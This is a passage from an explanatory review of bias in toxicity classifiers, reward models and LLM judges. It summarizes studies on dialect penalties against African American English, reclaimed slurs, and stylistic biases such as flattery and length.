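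The defense works if the conclusion is only that one method reached better combinations of these scores than another. Yang and colleagues go further when they call humor and helpfulness important for an intelligent assistant. To show that their method improves an assistant's humor, they would need evidence that the humor score reflects what users find funny.

Conclusions about trade-offs also need that evidence. Lee and colleagues found that balancing humor with helpfulness was harder to learn than balancing harmlessness with helpfulness, and required a different choice of training weights. If the humor scorer mainly rewards short, casual text and the helpfulness scorer rewards detail, some of this difficulty comes from training for short and long replies at once. The conflict might be much smaller with a humor scorer that gave high scores to thorough answers ending in a good joke.

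Even the ranking of methods can depend on which model scores the responses. When Lee and colleagues re-scored responses for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training, their method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the reinforcement learning methods. They did not repeat this check for humor.

Some of the strongest results in these papers also involve humor. The method in *Hypervolume Maximization* beat both of its competitors in all three comparisons on harmlessness and humor, but in only one of three on harmlessness and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues report their largest gain on helpfulness and humor, a 42% improvement in hypervolume, which measures the range and quality of the trade-offs a method can reach. On harmlessness and humor, their method did worse than the one it was compared with. These results may reflect real differences between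 the methods or quirks of one classifier. Re-scoring the same responses with a second measure of humor would help tell which.

The defense does not cover a developer who puts the classifier into a product. The model's Hugging Face page lists 1,259 downloads in one month but doesn't show what people used it for. A user who turns up an assistant's humor setting wants it to be funnier, but a policy trained on humor-no-humor has learned to write text that resembles the jokes in Dhiab's dataset, which nobody outside the project can inspect.

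## How toxicity classifiers come to penalize dialect and identity terms

Several of the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers are public, unlike the jokes used to train humor-no-humor. Researchers have used these public datasets to work out why classifiers give harmless text high toxicity scores.

One cause is annotation bias, in which the people who label the training texts misjudge some of them. For example, annotators who do not know African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, may mistake an ordinary phrase for an insult. Another cause is sampling bias, in which the collection of texts is lopsided, even if every label is correct. If most comments containing the word "gay" are abusive, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

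The founding studies, from 2017 to 2022, used classifiers much simpler than current models. The studies are still useful because the researchers could examine the texts, the labels and the classifier together, which is rarely possible with a commercial system.

### Sampling bias and identity terms

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examines a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions of the classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man."

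The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the share was the same in the training data, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the classifier could do well in training by treating the word as evidence of toxicity. Other identity terms were much less skewed. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, and "atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall.

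To test whether this imbalance caused the errors, the researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the most affected terms harmlessly. They then tested the classifier on template sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", filled in with different identity terms. The differences between terms in how often the classifier flagged harmless sentences shrank by 29% in total, while performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not shrink the differences. The imbalance was therefore a cause of the bias, although most of the differences remained after the correction.

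Sampling can also affect how a classifier treats dialect. Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so researchers often search for tweets that contain words from a list of hate terms. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes how this overrepresented AAE in a dataset that Davidson had helped to build. The search began with thousands of terms, but some of those associated with AAE speakers were much more common on Twitter than the rest. The classifier was therefore trained on a lot of AAE, mostly in tweets that contained a word from the list.

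### Annotation bias and AAE

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for annotation bias in two widely used collections of tweets labeled by crowdworkers. They estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the other.

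The AAE tweets in these collections might really have been more offensive, so the correlations alone do not show that the crowdworkers were wrong. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three groups of raters, with five people from each group rating each tweet. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race. The third was told to consider the author's likely race directly.

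| Information given to raters | AAE tweets rated as possibly offensive to anyone | AAE tweets rated as offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The table counts only "yes" answers, not "maybe". All the differences from the tweet-only group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect information on whether raters themselves were offended. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the extra information must have changed the ratings. It may have helped raters understand the tweets, but some raters may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. About three quarters of the raters were white.

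Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets with labels like these, then ran the classifiers on tweets whose vocabulary was typical of either Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on one dataset labeled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. Another labeled 17.8% of the Black-aligned tweets and 8.0% of the white-aligned ones as abusive. Using expert raters did not clearly solve the problem. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labeled one of the datasets, but the classifier trained on it still called Black-aligned tweets sexist almost twice as often (2.3% against 1.2%).

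The researchers then compared only tweets that contained the same word, to see whether vocabulary explained the gaps. Most of the gaps shrank, and some reversed. Among tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", one classifier labeled 58% of the Black-aligned tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. But among tweets containing "bitch", another classifier labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Particular words explain some of the difference between the groups, but probably not all of it.

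### False positive rates by group

A difference in flag rates is evidence of bias only if the two groups of texts are equally toxic. A more direct measure is the false positive rate, the share of a group's non-toxic texts that the classifier flags as toxic:

false positive rate for a group = flagged non-toxic texts in the group / all non-toxic texts in the group

In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 1,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 in standard American English, and 100 tweets in each group are toxic.

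| | AAE | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic tweets | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic tweets flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Non-toxic tweets | 900 | 900 |
| Non-toxic tweets flagged | 180 | 45 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all tweets flagged | 26% | 12.5% |

The African American English (AAE) and standard English tweets are toxic at the same rate, and the classifier catches the same share of toxic tweets in each group, but it flags AAE tweets about twice as often. More than two thirds of the flagged AAE tweets are harmless, compared with just over a third of the flagged standard English tweets. The classifier's overall accuracy of 87% does not show this difference.

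In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, a classifier trained on one collection of tweets wrongly labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive African American English (AAE) tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive white-aligned tweets. A classifier trained on a second collection wrongly labeled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. Yet the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). More than three quarters of the tweets in its collection were labeled offensive, and the share was presumably even higher for AAE tweets, so a classifier could usually be right by calling an AAE tweet offensive.

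These false positive rates are measured against the crowdworkers' labels, as if those labels were always correct. If a crowdworker wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier also flagged it, the flag counts as correct. The rates therefore exclude errors that the classifier learned from its annotators, and the actual false positive rate for AAE was probably higher.

Comparing flag rates avoids this problem but requires an assumption about how toxic each group's texts really are. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Davidson and colleagues could not rule out that some kinds of abuse were more common in one group's tweets. But they expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism and hate speech, if anything, because African Americans are often the targets.

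Bias can also enter through the attribute score itself, which training can use instead of a yes-or-no flag. Dixon and colleagues simulated a classifier that separated toxic from non-toxic comments well within each of three groups but gave everything in one group a higher score. A toxic comment had a 93% chance of outscoring a non-toxic one from the same group, but only a 79% chance when the groups were mixed. A developer who tested each group separately would find nothing wrong. But in a preference pair with one reply from the overscored group and one from another, the overscored reply could lose even if both were harmless.

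### Swear words and grammar

In an example from Sap and colleagues' 2019 paper, Perspective, a Jigsaw toxicity-scoring service now being retired, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Speakers of African American English understand both sentences as non-toxic, since "his ass" just means "him" with some emphasis. The example suggests that profanity could account for much of the difference in toxicity scores between dialects.

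Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They trained two classifiers on the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues had used, and ran them on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. In roughly 6,000 tweets with swear words, they replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

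After the replacement, the share of these tweets that one classifier labeled as offensive fell from 96% to 64%. The other classifier's "hate speech" labels fell from 28% to 5%, and its "abusive" labels from 68% to 51%. In one tweet, changing "yo ass" to "yo butt" changed the first classifier's label from hate speech to normal. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly reproduced the effect of swear words but found that its size depended on how they chose the replacements.

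Swear words do not fully explain the labels, since the classifier still marked the edited tweets as offensive more than twice as often as AAE tweets overall (28%). Imperfect editing may account for some of this. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 edited tweets by hand, 78% had kept their meaning and lost all their swear words.

Grammar seemed to matter much less. The researchers searched for four kinds of AAE grammar: "finna" (about to), the "be" in "he be working out" (which marks a habit), "ain't" and double negatives. The first classifier labeled 25% to 29% of the tweets in each category as offensive, about the same share as in the whole set. The category with double negatives contained only 138 tweets. All the tweets were also likely to be AAE, so the results cannot show whether a sentence in AAE grammar would score higher than the same sentence in standard grammar. Harris and colleagues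 recommend comparing such pairs of sentences in future work.

### Raters' attitudes

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found no significant difference between white and Black raters in how offensive they found posts in AAE. In the study, 641 Americans each rated the same 15 posts, five of which were in AAE and contained no vulgar words or anti-Black content. The researchers had expected a difference, since Black raters should find AAE tweets less offensive than white raters do if the tweets' high ratings come from white raters misunderstanding them.

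Political and social attitudes mattered somewhat more. In a second experiment, 173 people rated 571 posts, some with vulgar words. Conservative raters and those with more traditional values rated AAE posts as more offensive. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAE posts racist (a correlation of 0.09).

The same racist-beliefs scale correlated much more strongly (−0.51) with ratings of posts hostile to Black people, which people with higher scores rated as less offensive. Raters can therefore give a classifier examples of harmless AAE labeled toxic and real racism labeled acceptable. Hiring more Black raters may not be enough to correct the AAE ratings. In the 2019 experiment, telling raters about the dialect and the author changed the labels even though most of the raters were white.

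The researchers also compared Perspective's toxicity scores for the 571 posts with the human ratings. For posts with anti-Black content, the toxicity scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with ratings from people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

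### Newer classifiers and LLM judges

The problem persisted beyond the first generation of classifiers. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) tested Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and three tools that score the emotional tone of text. It used YouTube and Twitter posts and two sets of spoken interviews, and found that most of the methods were still biased against text with AAE expressions.

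An LLM judge could in principle do better, because a developer can explain in the prompt how to interpret a dialect. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested three small LLM judges on 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups. For English, they took statements that people had already rated for toxicity and used software to rewrite them in ten dialects, including AAE. This produced dialect pairs, each with one text in AAE and one with the same meaning in standard American English.

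The judges rated each statement from 1 to 5, and the researchers grouped the ratings into three levels of toxicity. Aya-23's level matched the human one for 61.2% of the standard English statements and 57.1% of the AAE versions. For Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, the figures were 63.5% and 59.4%. Agreement was about four percentage points lower on AAE for both judges. Their low agreement with people even on standard English was a bigger problem.

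Ratings that are too low and ratings that are too high both count as errors, so the lower accuracy does not show that the judges rated AAE as more toxic. People rated only the original statements, so the accuracy figures are valid only if the rewriting left the toxicity unchanged. The judges' prompt included a note that the statements were in various dialects and a question about whether dialect had affected their judgment. Sap and colleagues gave human raters similar information, and a judge with an ordinary prompt might do worse.

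*Policy Over Purpose* (November 2026) is a broader audit that uses slurs instead of dialect pairs. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose LLMs, including GPT-4o, with Perspective as a baseline. The test set contained 300 social media posts with the n-word, the b-word or the f-word (here the anti-gay slur). Members of the communities that these slurs target had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that the community had adopted the word as a sign of pride or friendship.

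About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, was between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs. Agreement was worst for the n-word and best for the b-word.

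WildGuard, a moderation model designed for conversations with chatbots, flagged every post with a reclaimed slur as harmful. OpenAI's moderation model also made the opposite mistake, giving many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score near zero. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) found that automated moderation on the livestreaming site Twitch flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting.

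ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, applies a written policy that developers can change. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average probability of a violation that the model assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The change corrected many false alarms but made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

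All of these models are from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, so newer models may do better. But a developer who scores training data with an older classifier still gets its errors.

### Whose judgment should count

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Harris and colleagues define "offensive language" as any text with profanity, even if the text is harmless. Under that definition, a classifier that flags "I saw his ass yesterday" is correct. Problems arise when a developer treats an "offensive" score as a measure of harm. There are good reasons to keep profanity out of some products, such as a homework helper for children, but developers should know that a profanity filter still penalizes dialects in which a particular swear word is ordinary speech.

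Reclaimed slurs are harder to label because the same sentence can be friendly from one person and hateful from another. Davidson and colleagues describe critics of an earlier dataset who argued that nobody should label the n-word with a final "a" offensive, because so many AAE speakers use it in everyday conversation. Davidson and colleagues agreed that African Americans should not be penalized for using it, but replied that this does not settle what to do when a white user directs the word at a Black user.

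Moderation systems can also harm the groups they are supposed to protect. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2021 study of prominent American drag queens on Twitter. A significant number of their accounts had higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts.

One proposed solution is to let members of the targeted group decide what counts as hate speech. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 raters from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities and collected the labels that Chance and Chang later used. The raters judged whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the targeted group and then assuming that the author did not.

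Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word differed on average by 0.42 from the share of raters who would report the post if its author was Black, but by only 0.14 from the share who would report it if the author was not Black. None of these posts scored below 0.40. In effect, Perspective scored them as if their authors were not Black. For the f-word, however, the two differences were almost equal, and for the b-word Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the ratings for an author from the group the slur targets.

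The raters also disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether a slur was reclaimed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.18 for the b-word, 0.07 for the f-word and 0.05 for the n-word. They agreed more on whether a use was derogatory, but alpha was still no higher than 0.33. In interviews, raters connected their judgments to their own histories with the words. The group was small and came from professional networks in AI, so it cannot represent these communities as a whole, but it does show that members of the same community do not always agree.

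This disagreement makes the low n-word scores in Chance and Chang's audit weak evidence that the models misunderstood the posts. The audit used the majority vote as the correct answer, but votes on the n-word posts agreed no better than chance, so even an excellent classifier might have scored near zero. WildGuard's result is stronger evidence because it flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, barely distinguishing between the two uses.

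Both community studies examine posts by people, whereas a developer training a chatbot scores the chatbot's own replies. A chatbot does not belong to any of these communities, and a developer could reasonably decide that it should never use the n-word, even in a friendly way. That would not justify penalizing "finna" or "he be working out". A single toxicity score does not let the developer make this distinction, because it does not show which words raised it.

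## What reward models and LLM judges favor besides quality

A reward model's overall score, like a toxicity score, does not show which features of the text produced it. One reply may score higher than another because it is more accurate, longer or better formatted. Reading the highest-scoring replies is not enough to separate these causes, because long replies often do contain more useful detail. Researchers therefore change one feature of a reply, keep everything else as constant as they can, and check whether the ranking changes.

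### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add more of that feature. Rewriting can change a text in unintended ways, so the language model then rewrote each new version to take the feature out again. Three people, four open reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the two rewritten versions of each answer.

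A preference for a feature is a bias only if people do not share it. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually chose the list too. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. They also chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, although the added length was mostly padding.

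In pairs of answers with and without flattery, LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The flattering version of an answer about exercise, for example, began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, often preferring flattery where people disliked it and rejecting it where people did not mind.

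Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in Skywork, the public preference dataset on which all four reward models were trained. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. Yet on the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn a slight imbalance in their training data into a strong preference. The correlations fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the reward models could also have picked up some preferences from the language models they were built on.

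### When style reverses a correct judgment

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether surface features can make a judge choose the worse of two responses. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, where people had already marked the better response. To test the effect of confident tone, the researchers use an LLM to make the worse response sound more certain and the better one less certain, without changing the rest of the content. They then count how many of a judge's originally correct choices become wrong.

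The answer-position test moves the worse response to first place, and the race test adds a statement such as "I am black" to the start of the better response. The table shows the percentage of correct choices that became wrong for six of the 18 models. The last column covers all the tests that apply to a model, including some not listed here.

| | Length | Confident tone | Formatting | Flattery | Position | Race | All tests |
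|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 11.2 | 5.9 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini (LLM judge) | 30.5 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (LLM judge) | 41.2 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 45.8 | 29.5 | 22.2 |
| Prometheus-7B (LLM judge) | 51.2 | 68.4 | 53.2 | 45.4 | 30.8 | 30.1 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5 | 6.3 | 20.4 | 13.7 | – | 21.1 | 11.4 |
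| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2 | 20.7 | 35.2 | 19.8 | – | 39.3 | 23.3 |

Reward models have no position score because they rate each response separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate of reversed choices of all 18 models and Prometheus the highest, even though Prometheus's developers had fine-tuned it for judging. A more confident tone reversed over two thirds of Prometheus's correct choices. Better formatting reversed 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct choices, and a line claiming that most people preferred the worse response reversed 19.5%.

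A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how easily it can be misled. The two reward models in the table chose the better response almost equally often before any changes (83.0% and 83.1%), but the second was twice as easy to mislead.

These rates may be too low for some features. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs on which another LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still agreed with the human preference. This removed 209 of the 500 pairs for length. In some of them the rewriting had probably changed which response was better, but in others Gemini may have chosen the longer response for its length, and removing those pairs would make the test easier for the other scorers. The race results are hard to interpret because a chatbot has no race, so a scorer could mark down a reply that opens with "I am black" because it is a strange thing for a chatbot to write.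 The strongest judges tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

LLM judges may also prefer text in their own style. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) lists this self-preference among the judge biases that earlier researchers measured, but JudgeBiasBench does not test for it. Self-preference is most worrying when the judge and the policy are closely related, as in LLM-jp-4, where the judge also generated most of the policy's example answers.

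Ahmad and colleagues also studied a bias that comes from the judge's prompt. They showed a small Llama model four worked examples, then had it decide whether answers to questions about videos were correct. In one dataset, human raters accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 86% when three of the four examples were marked correct, and 58% when three were marked incorrect. Only one set had mostly examples marked correct, and it also contained a different mix of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A judge that raises every response's score equally would still rank two responses in the right order. But more poor responses would clear an absolute cutoff, such as the rule in LLM-jp-4 that a chosen response must score above 6.

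### Reward models and African American English

If reward models favor standard American English regardless of quality, they disadvantage users who grew up speaking other dialects. Writers do not choose their native dialect the way they choose length or formatting. Toxicity classifiers often give harmless African American English (AAE) high toxicity scores, and a reward model could learn a similar bias from its preference data.

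*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 popular reward models on 1,843 response pairs from RewardBench, excluding those about programming. Software converted the prompts and both responses into African American English (AAE) by fixed rules. Ten rules change the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten change the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

All 17 reward models chose the better response less often in the African American English (AAE) version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. For the standard prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", a reward model correctly preferred a refusal. For the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave the PIN as "1234". The drop in accuracy means that preference labels would be wrong more often for conversations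 in this kind of AAE. It does not show a preference for standard English, because both responses in each AAE pair were in AAE.

Mire and colleagues tested for a preference by comparing each model's scores for the same response in the two dialects. They report Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by a standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. All 17 models scored the standard version higher on average, with effects from 0.44 to 1.03. If the score differences follow a bell curve, the standard version scored higher in roughly 67% to 85% of comparisons.

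The results were very different for dialect pairs that people had written. Most of these 2,365 pairs matched an AAE tweet with a crowdworker's rewrite in standard English.

| | Machine-translated replies | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models that scored standard English higher | 17 | 6 |
| Models that scored AAE higher | 0 | 9 |
| Models with no significant difference | 0 | 2 |
| Range of effects (positive favors standard English) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

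One possible explanation for the consistent preference for standard English is that the translation rules produce poor AAE, so the preference is partly for correct spelling. AAE speakers rated text converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated reply in the study spells "upload" as "uploat". A reward model that penalizes typos would penalize that spelling even if it had no bias against AAE.

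The other explanation is that the human-written test was a poor fit for reward models, which learn to score replies to prompts. The tweets were not replies, so Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty, and they acknowledge that the effect on the scores is unknown. Most tweets would also be odd replies from a chatbot in any dialect. The mixed results could therefore come from using the models on text they were never trained to score, and the models might still prefer standard English when they score conversations.

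*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that artificially generated AAE leads researchers to underestimate the effects of real dialect, which complicates the first explanation. If the same is true here, the machine-translated results would understate the effect. Mire and colleagues suggest having AAE speakers write prompts and replies in both dialects, which could settle the question. Without that test, the study is good evidence that reward models handle rule-generated AAE worse, but weak evidence about AAE as people write it.

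Mire and colleagues also found that reward models do not favor replies in the user's own dialect, at least with translated text. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models still scored the standard English reply higher, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85, only slightly smaller than the 0.39 to 0.96 for standard English prompts. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to answer everyone in standard English.

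Some speakers of African American English (AAE) may prefer replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite research by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. The drop in reward models' accuracy on AAE is easier to object to, because users who write in AAE gain nothing when a reward model picks the worse answer.

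### Rating texts side by side

LLM judges can score a response alone or next to its competitor. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats on 2,019 dialect pairs of tweets, which also make up most of Mire and colleagues' human-written set. Three language models rated each tweet alone and then next to its counterpart in the other dialect. They scored it from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, in six opposing pairs such as politeness and rudeness.

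The models rated the AAE tweets worse even when rating each tweet on its own. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate, with effects between 0.59 and 0.69. The effects for most other traits were smaller, and determination showed almost no difference. The gaps generally grew when the models rated the two versions side by side. DeepSeek-V3's effects increased by 52% on average, and every trait except determination had an effect above 0.5, up from about two thirds of the traits.

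The table shows some of the average ratings from the side-by-side format, with the standard version first and the AAE version second.

| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |
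| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

GPT-4.0-mini (the paper's name for a small OpenAI model) appears to rate the standard tweets as more articulate but less coherent than the AAE ones. This contradicts the paper's summary, so the two numbers may have been swapped by mistake.

Kondapally and colleagues also tested two other versions of Llama, which favored standard English on the same traits. Their side-by-side effects were smaller than those of Llama-3.1-8B, and comparing the tweets directly did not consistently widen the gap. The results for Llama-3.1-8B need some caution because it refused to rate about 40% of the tweets shown alone but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of ratings cover different tweets. The evidence that comparison enlarges the bias is strongest for DeepSeek-V3, which almost never refused.

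Some of the gap may come from features other than dialect. In one pair, the AAE tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "nite nite", while the standard version has "He is upstairs right now", "Night night" and more punctuation. A model rated the AAE tweet 5 for incoherence and the standard version 2. Dropping "is" is a regular feature of AAE grammar, but "nite" is an informal spelling common in many dialects, and the two effects can't be separated from these ratings.

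In the side-by-side format, telling the models which tweet was in which dialect widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. In Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment, similar information had the opposite effect on human raters, who became less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. The models and the human raters made different kinds of judgments, so the results are not directly comparable, and the prompt that named the dialects also put the standard tweet first. Still, a developer should not assume that mentioning the dialect will make an LLM judge fairer.

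The judging format matters because a preference pair records only which response won. Suppose a policy gives the same laundry advice in AAE and in standard English, and a judge scoring each reply alone gives both an 8. Under rules like those of LLM-jp-4, the tie produces no preference pair. If the judge instead compares the replies and must pick one, a slight preference for standard English is enough to make it reject the AAE reply. The resulting label is the same as if the judge had rejected that reply for giving harmful advice.

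Kondapally and colleagues cite work by Jeong and colleagues, who found that direct comparison exaggerates small differences in LLM judges' preferences. A similar problem could affect datasets that don't ask the judge to pick a winner. For example, UltraFeedback shows GPT-4 all four responses together, which could make the aspect scores more consistent but also increase the dialect bias.

Two things limit what these results imply for chatbot training. The models rated traits such as intelligence and politeness, not which tweet was more helpful. Most policies also write in standard English unless a user asks for something else, so the two replies in a typical preference pair do not differ in dialect. The bias would matter most for a policy that sometimes answers in AAE, because comparisons like these would train it to stop using it.

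### Sentiment labels that change with dialect

Developers might also have an LLM label sentiment, or whether a text sounds positive, negative or neutral. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* audits six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Flash translated 17,479 real tweets by speakers of African American English into standard English. The original and its translation received different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

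A label could change because the standard version lost some of the original's tone. To check for this, the researchers had Gemini translate each standard version back into AAE. They then looked only at tweets where the model gave both AAE versions the same label and native speakers had found the back-translation natural. For 13% to 48% of these tweets, the standard version still got a different sentiment label.

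The lower end of that range is more informative than the upper end. Gemma 3 (13%) labeled the two AAE versions consistently, so most of its remaining label changes probably come from the switch to standard English. Llama-3.1-70B (48%) often changed its label even between two AAE versions of the same tweet, and the check does not remove that kind of instability. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would match itself on a third of the AAE pairs, and would then label two thirds of the standard English versions of those tweets differently. The figures are evidence of unreliable labels for one dialect or the other, but not of bias against AAE, because they do not show whether AAE tweets got more negative labels.

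The audit also tested whether the models continue AAE tweets in AAE or in standard English. Given the start of a tweet and two possible endings, Phi-4 chose the standard English ending 59.9% of the time, whereas Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63.4% of the time. When the audit compared the probabilities each model assigned to the endings, sentences with constructions such as "ain't nobody" produced the strongest lean toward standard English in all six models.

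This result differs from that of Harris and colleagues, who found that grammar made little difference to toxicity labels, but both can be right. A language model assigns lower probability to forms that were rare in its training text, which is not the same as rating them toxic or unhelpful. A scorer based on probabilities could therefore penalize AAE grammar that has little effect on a toxicity classifier.

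### Whose opinions reward models match

Many questions are matters of opinion and have no better answer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the answers that Americans in 60 demographic groups gave to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions. Reward models produce scores rather than survey answers, so Elle used each model to score every answer option and converted the scores into percentages. For example, scores of 1.0 and 0.5 on a question with two options become 62% and 38%. The closer these percentages are to the share of a group choosing each option, the better the model matches that group.

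The seven models' rankings of which groups they matched best were broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The best-matched people came from the American South and had less formal education. Agreement was very high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but low for ethnic groups (0.30). Overall, how closely a model matched people depended more on the model than on the group. In a second dataset, of people's conversations with chatbots, the best model scored 0.93 for its match with all participants and the worst scored 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1.

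The conversion into percentages may explain part of the ranking. If a reward model's scores for the options are close together, the percentages come out nearly equal, which resembles any group whose members are evenly split. Such a group could rank highly because its members disagree, even if the reward model has no strong preference among the options. That would fit Elle's finding that groups with more extreme political views ranked poorly. Most of the data dates from the third quarter of 2024, so the models are old.

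Elle also tried to shift the reward models' opinions by adding a line to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female." This barely changed how well the models' opinions matched the group's, and most models matched better without it. A developer who wants a reward model to reflect a particular group's views will probably need to change the training data rather than the prompt.

### Benchmark scores and stereotypes

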